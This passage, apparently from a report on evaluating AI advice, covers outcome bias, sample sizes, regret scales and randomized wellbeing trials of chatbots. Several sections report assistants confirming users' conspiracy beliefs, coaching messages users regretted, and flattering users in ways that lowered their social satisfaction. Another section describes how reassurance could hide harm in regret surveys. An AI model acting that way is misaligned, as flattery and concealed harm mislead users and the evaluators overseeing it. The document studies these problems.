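n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 cases per group. Distinguishing 70% from 65% would take almost 1,400 per group. No individual user will have that many comparable experiences, but a developer whose assistant answers millions of questions could collect them in a day if it had a way to learn the results.

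### Hiding the result, averaging and adjusting

The most direct remedy is to have people rate the advice before they learn the result. Asking them to disregard a result they already know is much weaker, since Baron and Hershey's students and Aiyer and colleagues' 44 participants showed the bias despite believing that results shouldn't count. Users learn their own results, so the raters usually have to be outsiders, such as the physicians who scored clinic notes at Penda. After recording these ratings, evaluators can reveal what happened and ask whether the assistant missed or misstated anything it could have known. They can then have the raters score the advice again and compare the two ratings to see how much the result changed each rater's judgment.

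The precaution also makes sense for language models that act as judges. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work in which models' comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome. It also distinguishes telling a judge to ignore information from withholding that information. Removing the result from a model's input is easy, but evaluators also need to remove later notes that reveal it.

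Rating the advice itself can save a lot of time. If raters' scores for two assistants differed by half a standard deviation, about 63 cases per assistant would be enough to detect the difference, without waiting to see how the advice turned out. This doesn't help if raters prefer advice that doesn't work, so some studies still have to follow people up.

Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck that varies independently from case to case, but it doesn't correct for one assistant receiving harder cases. Suppose assistant A succeeds in 80% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and assistant B succeeds in 75% and 45%. If 80% of A's cases are hard and 80% of B's are easy, A succeeds 56% of the time overall and B 69%, even though A is better at both kinds. Adjusting for difficulty means comparing them on the same mix of cases. If half are easy and half are hard, A succeeds 65% of the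 time and B 60%.

Such an adjustment accounts only for recorded differences, preferably ones recorded before the assistant could influence the record. Randomly assigning cases to assistants also balances unrecorded differences, apart from chance variation.

Averaging many ratings doesn't remove outcome bias. In Aiyer and colleagues' experiment, success added 1.36 points to the rating of a physician's decision. If raters know the results and react as strongly, an assistant that succeeds 10 percentage points more often only because its cases are easier will have an average rating about 0.14 points higher, however many cases they rate.

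Some luck also affects many people at once. If an assistant tells 353 clients to buy shares just before the market rises, their gains largely reflect the same piece of luck. When results within a group have a correlation of ρ, n cases provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 353 clients are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Adding clients in the same year barely helps, so the evaluator needs results from other years and market conditions.

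Outcome measures can also miss rare disasters. An assistant whose investment advice ruins one client in 1,000 has about a 70% chance of ruining no one in 353 independent cases. A financial expert reading the advice might notice the danger in the first case.

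## Follow-up reports of regret and satisfaction

Experts can judge advice early, but the people who took it live with the results and can say later whether they are glad they did. Follow-up surveys often ask about decision regret, the wish to have chosen otherwise. Medical researchers have measured it for more than 20 years, usually with the same five questions.

### The Decision Regret Scale

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, created the questions because they could find no validated way to measure regret after health care decisions. People say how far they agree, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), that the decision was right, that they regret it, that they would choose the same again, that the choice did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional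 conflict* explains the scoring. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 100:

item score = (answer − 1) × 25

For the statements about regret and harm, the researcher subtracts the result from 100, so that a higher number always means more regret. The final score is the average of the five item scores. Suppose a patient answers 2, 4, 3, 4 and 2. The item scores are 25, 25, 50, 25 and 25, so the patient's regret score is 30.

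Only one of the statements mentions regret. Two are about whether the decision was good, and one is about whether it did harm. A patient who chose sensibly but was unlucky can truthfully report harm, so luck affects the score even if the patient judges the decision fairly. None of the statements mentions an adviser. Someone who ignored an assistant's good advice may regret the decision, and the score would count against the assistant unless the evaluator also asked whether the person had followed the advice.

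Brehaut and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients facing different decisions. Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer related questions consistently, ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. People with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and more conflicted about it (0.31 to 0.52). The correlation with overall quality of life was only about −0.25 to −0.27, so regret scores accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in quality of life. A weak correlation is partly expected, since a good decision can't cure every illness. But it means the scale is much better established as a measure of how people feel about a decision than of how well they are doing.

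According to *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*, the original validation didn't check whether people give similar answers when asked again. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) did check this and found acceptable stability among Chinese patients (0.71, where 1 is perfect). The scale performed poorly in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, where its alpha was 0.40 and the researchers advised caution about every result that used it.

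Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2022) reports that the scale still had good internal consistency among 2,534 Italian students. However, the students were imagining small choices, such as whether to watch a film or clean the house. The study doesn't show whether the scale would work for someone who changed careers on a chatbot's advice.

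Under the terms on the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page, anyone may use the scale free of charge but may change its wording only to name a particular decision. The main expense is finding people again after the consequences have occurred.

### Better decisions without less regret

Trials of patient decision aids show how regret changes when help improves a decision. These aids set out the options, give evidence about their benefits and harms, and help patients work out what matters to them, roughly as a good AI adviser should. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research network Cochrane, combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Each result below comes only from the trials that measured that outcome.

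| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as common |
| Informed choice that matched the patient's values | 1.75 times as common |
| Decision regret (0 to 100) | 1.2 points lower (interval: 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) |

In *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, individual trials found that women considering breast reconstruction learned more from the websites, but three trials together found no significant difference in regret. An evaluator who relied on regret would have concluded that the websites had no effect.

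One explanation is that there was little regret to remove. *Time pressure predicts decisional regret in men with localized prostate cancer* found scores so bunched near zero that it divided men into those scoring 5 or less and those scoring higher. Decision aids may also create some regret by showing people attractive options that they then have to give up. Or perhaps better-informed choices turned out no better on average. The pooled results can't distinguish between these explanations.

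The Cochrane reviewers rate the evidence of no difference in regret as high-certainty, but an average can hide a worthwhile improvement. If 10% of patients have serious regret and score 60, while the rest score 10, the average is 15. An aid that spared half of the unhappy patients their regret would lower the average to 12.5, and that 2.5-point change is still inside the review's interval. Evaluators should therefore report how many people have high scores as well as the average. They will have to choose the threshold before seeing the data because nobody has validated one, as the prostate cancer researchers point out.

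### Regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for regret that users expressed without being asked. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers were studying what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers people to the extent that it leads them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion or the user repeatedly asks it to make personal decisions. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred,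 such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief.

A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe and checked the moderate and severe cases for signs of actual disempowerment. To protect privacy, the researchers then worked from model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

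Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% (about 720 conversations), and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% (about 270). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

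One summary covers about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them on, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. Many regretted it immediately, saying the words didn't sound like them. Some had been blocked or rejected, or had made a quarrel worse. Another summary covers about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods that the assistant had confirmed. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and the consequences included lost money and legal trouble. Most still expressed belief rather than regret.

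Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall. So did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values were rated well below average.

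These results don't show that people who send AI-written messages usually regret it. The researchers identified actions that conflicted with users' values partly by looking for expressions of regret, so people who were happy with what they sent were unlikely to be counted. Sharma and colleagues give the same reason for the low ratings. The result for false beliefs is more informative because an action based on a false belief counted whether or not the user regretted it.

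People can regret advice only if they find out that something went wrong and connect it to the advice. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, regret was much more common with one assistant than with the other after the researchers had told every buyer whether the product was suitable. Someone who still believes the conspiracy theory has not had that kind of correction.

Unnoticed harm can make the more harmful of two assistants look better in a survey of regret. Suppose assistant A gives harmful advice to 10 of its 100 users, and all 10 realize it. Assistant B harms 20 of its 100 users but keeps reassuring them, so only 5 realize it. In a survey, 10% of A's users and 5% of B's would report regret, although B harmed twice as many. Developers who trained assistants to reduce reported regret would therefore reward reassurance as well as good advice.

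The study also covers only one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately, so the researchers could not follow users over time. Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, since many people who regret something never return to tell the chatbot. But the classifier also makes mistakes, and a model reading a transcript can't check whether someone who reports being followed is actually being followed. A false alarm in one conversation in 10,000 would produce 150 cases, about a fifth of the 720 apparent false beliefs. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

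The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a different reply. The same pattern appeared across all subject areas, so the topic of conversation doesn't easily explain it. The researchers also tested whether a standard reward model would score disempowering replies higher, using 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering ones much. Users' approval of these conversations therefore doesn't necessarily carry over into training.

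### Showing people their own records

Some people change their assessment when they see information they had overlooked. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people ask chatbots for a verdict on personal questions, such as what to do or what somebody's message means, rather than for options or possible interpretations. They recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants first said how they used AI, then uploaded their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages. A language model sorted the messages, and each participant saw charts of their habits with examples from their own chats.

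Only 12 of the 52 had correctly identified their most frequent kind of use. As a group, they had ranked asking AI to make a decision fourth, but it was the most common use in their records. They had ranked asking for different perspectives second, but it was second to last in the records.

After seeing the charts, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less than they would like. When asked what they would change, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI for verdicts. One said they felt "a little gross" on seeing the results.

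Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how the advice turned out, so people's dislike of their reliance on it doesn't show that it harmed them. A person may feel embarrassed about asking for decisions that worked out well. The chart labels may also have influenced people. The researchers avoided mentioning harms, but "Tell me what to think or do" sounds less admirable than "Help me work it out myself". No group answered without seeing the charts, so the study can't show how many of the 23 already felt that way. Of the 139 people eligible to donate their data, 87 never finished, and these may have included people who were especially uneasy about their chat histories.

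Discomfort doesn't necessarily lead to change, either. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described feeling ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge. When they got stuck, some turned to it even more, and the researchers think the emotional distress left them with less reason to stop. Cheng and colleagues recorded intentions, so finding out whether anyone used AI differently would require checking the same people's chat histories later.

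### Consumer surveys of harm

Surveys that ask directly about harm produce much larger numbers than Sharma and colleagues' transcripts. In July 2026 Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, announced that chatbot advice had harmed more than five million people in the UK. The polling company Opinium had surveyed 2,000 adults for Uswitch. Of the 837 who had turned to AI for advice, 23% said a chatbot had at some point given them wrong advice that caused a real problem. Another 13% weren't sure.

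The estimate covers problems that vary widely in seriousness. Among those reporting a problem, 30% mentioned embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. Uswitch estimates that 1.3 million people had a financial loss, but this is based on only about 48 respondents (25% of 23% of 837).

PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a similar American survey from 2025, in which 19% of 2,000 adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may benefit if people distrust chatbots and look for human advice. Uswitch gains publicity from a striking headline. Both companies had a reason to ask about harm and emphasize it, though that doesn't make the answers false.

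The lack of a comparison group is a more basic problem. Friends, websites and professionals give bad advice too, and some people would have lost money by following their own instincts. Uswitch's published questions also don't cover advice that solved a problem.

The surveys and the transcripts don't necessarily conflict, because Uswitch counted people over all the time they had used chatbots, while Sharma and colleagues counted single conversations. If each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a problem, about 26% of people would have had at least one problem after 300 conversations. Surveys can also pick up harms that users noticed but never mentioned to the chatbot, though not harms that users never noticed.

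### Memory, blame and mood

People who know how a decision turned out may still misremember the options they had. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review of experiments, describes how people credit the option they picked with good features that belonged to the one they rejected. Every study in the review that tested for this kind of error found it. Someone who accepted a job on an assistant's advice might therefore remember the job as offering better hours than it did, and report less regret than the original facts justify.

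People also have a motive to defend their decisions. Those who have left a partner or spent their savings find it easier to conclude that they were right than to accept that they made a serious mistake they can't undo. A comparison group helps if its members defend their choices to the same extent, because the distortion then affects both averages equally. But an assistant that praises the user's decision every time it comes up could make users defend their choices more than the comparison group does.

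Advice can also change whom people blame for a bad outcome. Diotaiuti and colleagues describe a theory that people regret a decision more when they feel responsible for it. If so, people who let an assistant decide for them may feel less regret than people who decided alone, even when the outcomes are equally bad.

Current mood may also influence reports of regret. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* reports on 3,408 men who answered a question about regret an average of 16.5 years after having their prostate removed. Nearly 11% regretted the operation, and the odds of regret were 2.3 times as high among men with depressive symptoms. Depression may make people judge old decisions more harshly, but regret may also contribute to depression, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects.

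### Who answers, and when

The timing of a survey can favor one kind of advice. Diotaiuti and colleagues cite research in which people thinking about the past week mostly regretted things they had done, while those thinking about the past year more often regretted things they had failed to do. An assistant that talks people out of moving abroad or starting a business could therefore do well in a survey after a month and badly in one after five years. Evaluators should choose survey dates in advance, based on when the consequences are likely to appear, and survey the comparison group on the same dates. They should also include people who decided not to act, since they can report missed opportunities.

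Missing answers can also bias follow-up reports. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment* cites a review of hospital surveys in which nonresponse skewed evaluations upward, with some evidence that nonresponse was related to how ill patients were. Evaluators can reduce nonresponse by asking at the start for a way to reach people outside the app, and by paying them to answer even if they have stopped using the assistant. If many answers are still missing, evaluators can use information recorded before the advice to see how nonrespondents differed from those who replied.

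### Wording the questions

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The Decision Regret Scale mixes favorable and unfavorable statements to counter this, but the correction is incomplete. A person who strongly agrees with all five statements gets item scores of 0, 100, 0, 100 and 0, which average to a regret score of 40. If all five had been favorable, the same answers would have produced a score of 0. A mid-range score may therefore indicate moderate regret or careless answering, and researchers need to look at the individual answers to tell which.

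*Patient Satisfaction Measurement* cites a recommendation to replace agree-disagree answers with answers that fit each question. An evaluator could ask people how the advice affected their decision, with answers from "made it much worse" to "made it much better", instead of asking whether they agree that the advice was helpful. *The semantic differential questionnaire format warrants consideration for use in healthcare settings* describes another option, in which people mark a position between two opposite statements. Either format would also let evaluators ask separately about the advice, the decision and the result, which the regret scale combines.

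Who receives the answers may matter less, at least for simple questions. *Does it matter whether the recipient of patient questionnaires in general practice* describes a randomized trial in which patients returned questionnaires either to their own doctor's practice or to an independent researcher. Reported satisfaction didn't differ between the groups, but some secondary results did, and the researchers suspect that patients gave more socially acceptable answers to detailed questions about their behavior. An evaluator asking whether someone followed a chatbot's advice should probably not involve the company that makes the chatbot in the survey.

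Asking people whether they regret a decision can cause regret. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast cancer patient who began to feel regret when researchers asked her about it. Repeated surveys could therefore create some of the regret they record. Evaluators can test for this by randomly selecting some participants to answer only the final survey and comparing them with those who answered every survey.

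None of these precautions reveals harm that people haven't noticed. To detect it, evaluators could ask about regret, show people facts they may have missed, such as the fees on an investment they bought, and then ask again. The change in their answers would indicate how much the first depended on not knowing those facts. Given Oman and colleagues' experience, this makes most sense when people can still act on what they learn, for instance by moving their money.

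## Wellbeing scales in randomized trials

Wellbeing scales are standard sets of questions about how people feel or how their lives are going. People can answer them without thinking about the assistant, whereas they can regret advice only if they connect it with what went wrong. In a randomized trial, researchers estimate the effect of the help by comparing the scores of people who received different help. Trials of chatbots have mostly found small differences or none. The chatbots may have done little for people, or the trials may have been badly suited to detecting their effects.

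### What the questions cover

Researchers measure life satisfaction by asking people to judge their life as a whole. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, asks how satisfied people are with their life nowadays, from 0 to 10. Mood scales usually cover a shorter period. On one of the most common, the PANAS, people rate how strongly they feel 20 emotions, such as "proud" and "upset". It gives separate scores for positive and negative feelings, because someone who becomes less upset doesn't necessarily become prouder.

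The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, such as how often people feel they lack companionship. Other scales screen for symptoms of illness. On the PHQ-2, people rate from 0 to 3 how often in the past two weeks they have felt down and how often they have lost interest in things. A total of 3 or more is a reason to check for depression, and the GAD-2 is used the same way for anxiety. Broader scales cover several aspects of wellbeing at once. *GROW* (2026), a study of an AI wellbeing coach, used the PERMA-Profiler, which measures the five parts of Seligman's list and adds questions on health, negative emotion and loneliness.

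Researchers check these scales for consistency and stability, as they do with the Decision Regret Scale. They also compare symptom scales with clinicians' diagnoses and check whether life satisfaction scores fall after events such as losing a job. Another check is factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), depression, anxiety and general wellbeing formed one group, while loneliness and social connectedness formed another. An assistant could therefore affect one group but not the other, and a single combined score might hide the change.

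A scale can pass all these checks and still be a poor choice for a trial because it barely responds to improvement. If people give nearly the same answer every month, the scale is reliable, but it may be too stable to show the effect of modest help. The PHQ-2 has only seven possible scores, and most people in the general population already score near the bottom, which indicates few depressive symptoms, so even very good advice can hardly improve their score.

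### Twenty minutes of advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested everyday advice of the kind many people seek from chatbots. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Their first version reported on 2,302 British adults who talked to GPT-4o. According to Yamashita (2026) in the Japanese news site ITmedia, the August 2026 version covers 6,474 people and adds Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

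Participants answered questions about their mood and wellbeing and chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot. In eight conditions, participants discussed a personal problem. These eight combined three choices: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete actions, and whether the chatbot could see the participant's personal details. In the control condition, participants talked about their hobbies and interests. Everyone repeated the wellbeing questions right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later.

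In the August version, between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 55.4% of those who had talked about hobbies. More than 65% followed the advice even when it carried high stakes. At the follow-up, those who had discussed a problem were no better off than the hobby group. Wellbeing had risen in both groups right after the conversation, though less among those who had discussed a problem, and then returned to roughly its starting level.

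The larger trial left the main conclusion unchanged. Adding two models from other developers makes it much less likely that the result was specific to GPT-4o. The hobby group's rate of following advice was slightly lower than the 59.5% in the first version. Potentially harmful replies were still rare, but their rate rose from 0.09% to 0.33%. A screening model caught these replies and had the chatbot try again, so participants never saw them. Without the screening, 73 people would have seen at least one, according to Studio Pahoo (2026), a personal Japanese website. The advice in the trial was therefore somewhat safer than what the same models would give unscreened.

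According to the first version of the paper, Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. The advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group immediately after the conversation and 0.02 lower at the follow-up, with an interval at follow-up from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the follow-up score by 0.05 compared with advice given without them, but the personalized advice did no better than talking about hobbies.

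People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who didn't, but people who followed a tip about their hobby gained at least as much. Without this control group, an evaluator might have taken the gains as proof that the advice worked. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were ready to make changes would have felt better anyway. When asked directly whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the difference was almost identical for personal problems and hobbies.

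Around 6–8% of participants in each condition moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, or worsened by a meaningful amount. The rates were similar in the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, so most of these changes were probably normal variation over a few weeks. Without a control group, a company that surveyed only its users might conclude that its chatbot had caused them.

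### What the comparison group changes

The UK trial had no group that skipped the conversation. Wellbeing rose after both kinds of conversation, so comparing advice with no conversation would probably have shown a benefit in the survey taken right afterward. Compared with a chat about hobbies, the advice appeared to do slight harm. Both comparisons are valid, but the first tests whether talking to the chatbot improves people's mood, while the second tests whether talking about a problem improves it more than talking about something pleasant.

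A trial of the wellbeing app Flourish used a comparison more favorable to the app. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to six weeks of access to the app or to a waiting list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with the app had more positive feelings and less loneliness than those on the waiting list. Part of the benefit was that some positive feelings declined less during the term. The trial detected no difference in negative feelings such as anxiety and anger. The analysis included all the students who got the app, even those who hardly used it, so the result doesn't come only from enthusiastic users.

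Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, while those with the app had an activity, regular attention and a reason to expect improvement. Any of these could have raised their scores without the AI contributing much. Another student trial, described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), tried to separate these influences. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group chatted daily with a supportive AI companion, one texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and one wrote a single sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted with another student became measurably less lonely, and the AI companion did no better than the journal.

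The 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, which Fang and colleagues reported, compared versions of ChatGPT among 981 people who used it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The trial assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The first analysis suggested that the voice versions reduced loneliness compared with text, but less so with heavy use. The updated analysis found no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic. The trial provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT itself makes people lonelier, because every participant used it.

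| Trial | Comparison group | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| UK advice trial | People who chatted about hobbies | What discussing a problem adds to a pleasant conversation |
| Flourish | People on a waiting list | The effect of the whole app, including attention and expectations |
| Student loneliness trial | People who kept a journal or texted a stranger | Whether the AI does more than a small daily habit, or than a person |
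| OpenAI and MIT | People who used other versions of ChatGPT | The effect of voice or topic, but not of ChatGPT |

Random assignment can also make the help less like what people seek for themselves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, in a four-week trial with the same daily format as OpenAI and MIT's, AI support had an advantage only when people had chosen it. Someone who wants to discuss a divorce with a chatbot may get more from it than someone assigned to do so, and an average over everyone assigned to the conversation could miss that difference.

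Studying people who already use an assistant avoids this artificiality but makes it harder to tell cause from effect. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 Claude users and found that wellbeing was more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. People who used it more intentionally may have benefited more, but people who are doing well may also find it easier to use an assistant intentionally.

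### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people required to detect a difference of d standard deviations is approximately

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The sample size calculation uses the same constants as the comparison of two success rates. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations requires 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.10², or about 1,570 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the required number, so detecting an effect of 0.05 requires almost 6,300 people per group. An effect of 0.30 requires only about 175.

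By this formula, the loneliness trial, with about 100 students per group, was likely to detect a difference only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The AI companion could have been moderately better or worse than the journal without the trial detecting it.

Measuring wellbeing before a trial and adjusting for it in the analysis reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation between people was there from the start. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, a trial looking for an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would need about 800 people per group instead of 1,570.

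Dropout increases the number of people a trial must recruit, particularly in long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and reached 439 of them (37%) about a year later. A trial that lost people at that rate would have to recruit more than 4,200 per group to finish with 1,570. In the first version of the UK trial, about 95% of participants returned after two to three weeks. Short trials are much cheaper partly because they lose fewer people, but they can't detect benefits that take a year to appear.

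### Why one conversation rarely shows up

Effects on life satisfaction from a single conversation are likely to be smaller than any of these figures. If answers to the 0-to-10 question have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations is 0.2 points, which is what a trial would find if the conversation raised one person in five by a whole point. People answer that question by thinking about their health, money, work and family, most of which will be the same three weeks after a chat. Good career advice might eventually change one of these, but finding a new job can take months. Mood responds faster but also returns to its usual level sooner. In the month-long trial behind *Neural steering vectors*, one conversation likewise had no effect on emotional or social health.

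The control group dilutes the effect further. In the UK trial, about 20 percentage points more people followed advice after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby. If following any advice raised wellbeing by a respectable 0.2 standard deviations, and nothing else differed between the groups, their averages would differ by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 9,800 people per group, or around 5,000 with a baseline correlation of 0.7.

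Researchers can partly avoid this by measuring something closer to the advice. Someone who asks how to sleep better could report hours of sleep, and someone with a difficult manager could say how things are at work. The advice is more likely to change these than satisfaction with life as a whole. But such a measure can miss harm to other parts of the person's life, for example if they sleep better because they have stopped seeing friends in the evening.

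Trials can also study repeated conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) builds on the UK trial by studying the effects of personalization over time. An assistant that draws on dozens of past conversations may know far more about a user than GPT-4o learned from one questionnaire, so the small benefit Luettgau and colleagues found from personal details may understate the benefit of personalization. In their first version, personal details also made people slightly more likely to follow the advice, and that effect may be understated too.

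### What a null result permits

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the trial couldn't measure it well, and the interval shows which. Suppose an evaluator has decided in advance that a gain of less than 0.10 standard deviations is too small to matter. The interval from the first version of the UK trial runs from −0.07 to 0.04, so the evaluator can conclude that advice and hobby talk had practically the same average effect on that score. If a smaller trial had found the same average with an interval from −0.30 to 0.26, the evaluator couldn't rule out that advice was considerably better or worse than hobby talk.

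The choice of 0.10 is a value judgment. A gain of 0.04 would be a poor result for a course of therapy, but it might be a good one for a free 20-minute conversation, especially if millions of people have it.

Even a precise null result applies only to the comparison and measures used. The UK trial gives good reason to doubt that one conversation about a problem improves general wellbeing more than one about hobbies. It doesn't show that the advice was useless, because a person who learned how to treat a rash or ask for a raise may have got what they wanted and still given the same answers about their mood. The trial also provides little evidence about people in crisis, whom its designers deliberately did not recruit, or about people who confide in a chatbot every night.

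An average effect near zero can also hide gains for some people and losses for others. In the UK trial, symptoms worsened at similar rates in every condition, which makes large hidden harms less likely but doesn't rule out harm to a small group. If advice seriously harmed 1% of people and slightly helped the rest, the average might not change, and the share whose symptoms worsened might rise only from 7% to 8%.

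### Two weeks without AI

As chatbots become common, researchers find it harder to recruit people who have never used one, but they can pay users to stop. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT any messages. Because both groups had some experience of going without assistants, their expectations should differ less.

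Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Among the 442 people who answered a further survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could affect loneliness, even though 84% of the participants used it most often for productivity, because people who can't ask an assistant ask somebody else. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. However, only about 8% of the written responses mentioned turning to people for help that AI would have given, while 42% reported little or no change in social life.

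The finding is plausible but fragile. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than the simple formula suggests, but the p-value of 0.028 still implies an interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Loneliness was also one of two hypotheses they registered separately and tested without adjustment. The result would not pass a strict correction for two tests, which requires a p-value below 0.025.

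By the final survey of the main experiment, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group. If the control group lost more of its sociable members, those who remained would look lonelier for reasons unrelated to AI. Reweighting the results to account for dropout gave similar estimates, but it corrects the problem only to the extent that the recorded differences explain why people left. The bonuses may also have influenced the results, since people who complied received $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the control group.

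With those payments and $22.25 each for the surveys, Zhao and colleagues would have owed participants about $40,000 if everyone had complied and finished. Eligible users had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who depend on it most. METR had a similar problem with programmers who refused to work without AI.

Even if the effect is real, it's only part of how an assistant affects its users. An assistant could save people hours of work and leave them slightly lonelier, and a loneliness scale would measure only the loneliness. Zhao and colleagues also asked how long people worked each day and found no significant difference, but hours worked don't measure how much people got done.

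### When the standard moves

Someone's answers on a wellbeing scale can change because their life has changed or because they judge it differently. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found signs that a flattering assistant changes how people judge their lives. The study divided 1,364 participants into four groups. For three weeks, three of the groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI, which affirmed the views of one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. The fourth group used no AI.

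After each conversation, people with the sycophantic AI felt better, more understood and more inclined to follow its advice than those with the other two. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A developer who chose between these two assistants by ratings at the end of each chat would therefore have picked the one whose users were less satisfied with their social lives.

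The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. A friend who listens well but sometimes disagrees may seem less understanding after 20 minutes with a chatbot that never disagrees. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and people with smaller gaps tended to be less satisfied.

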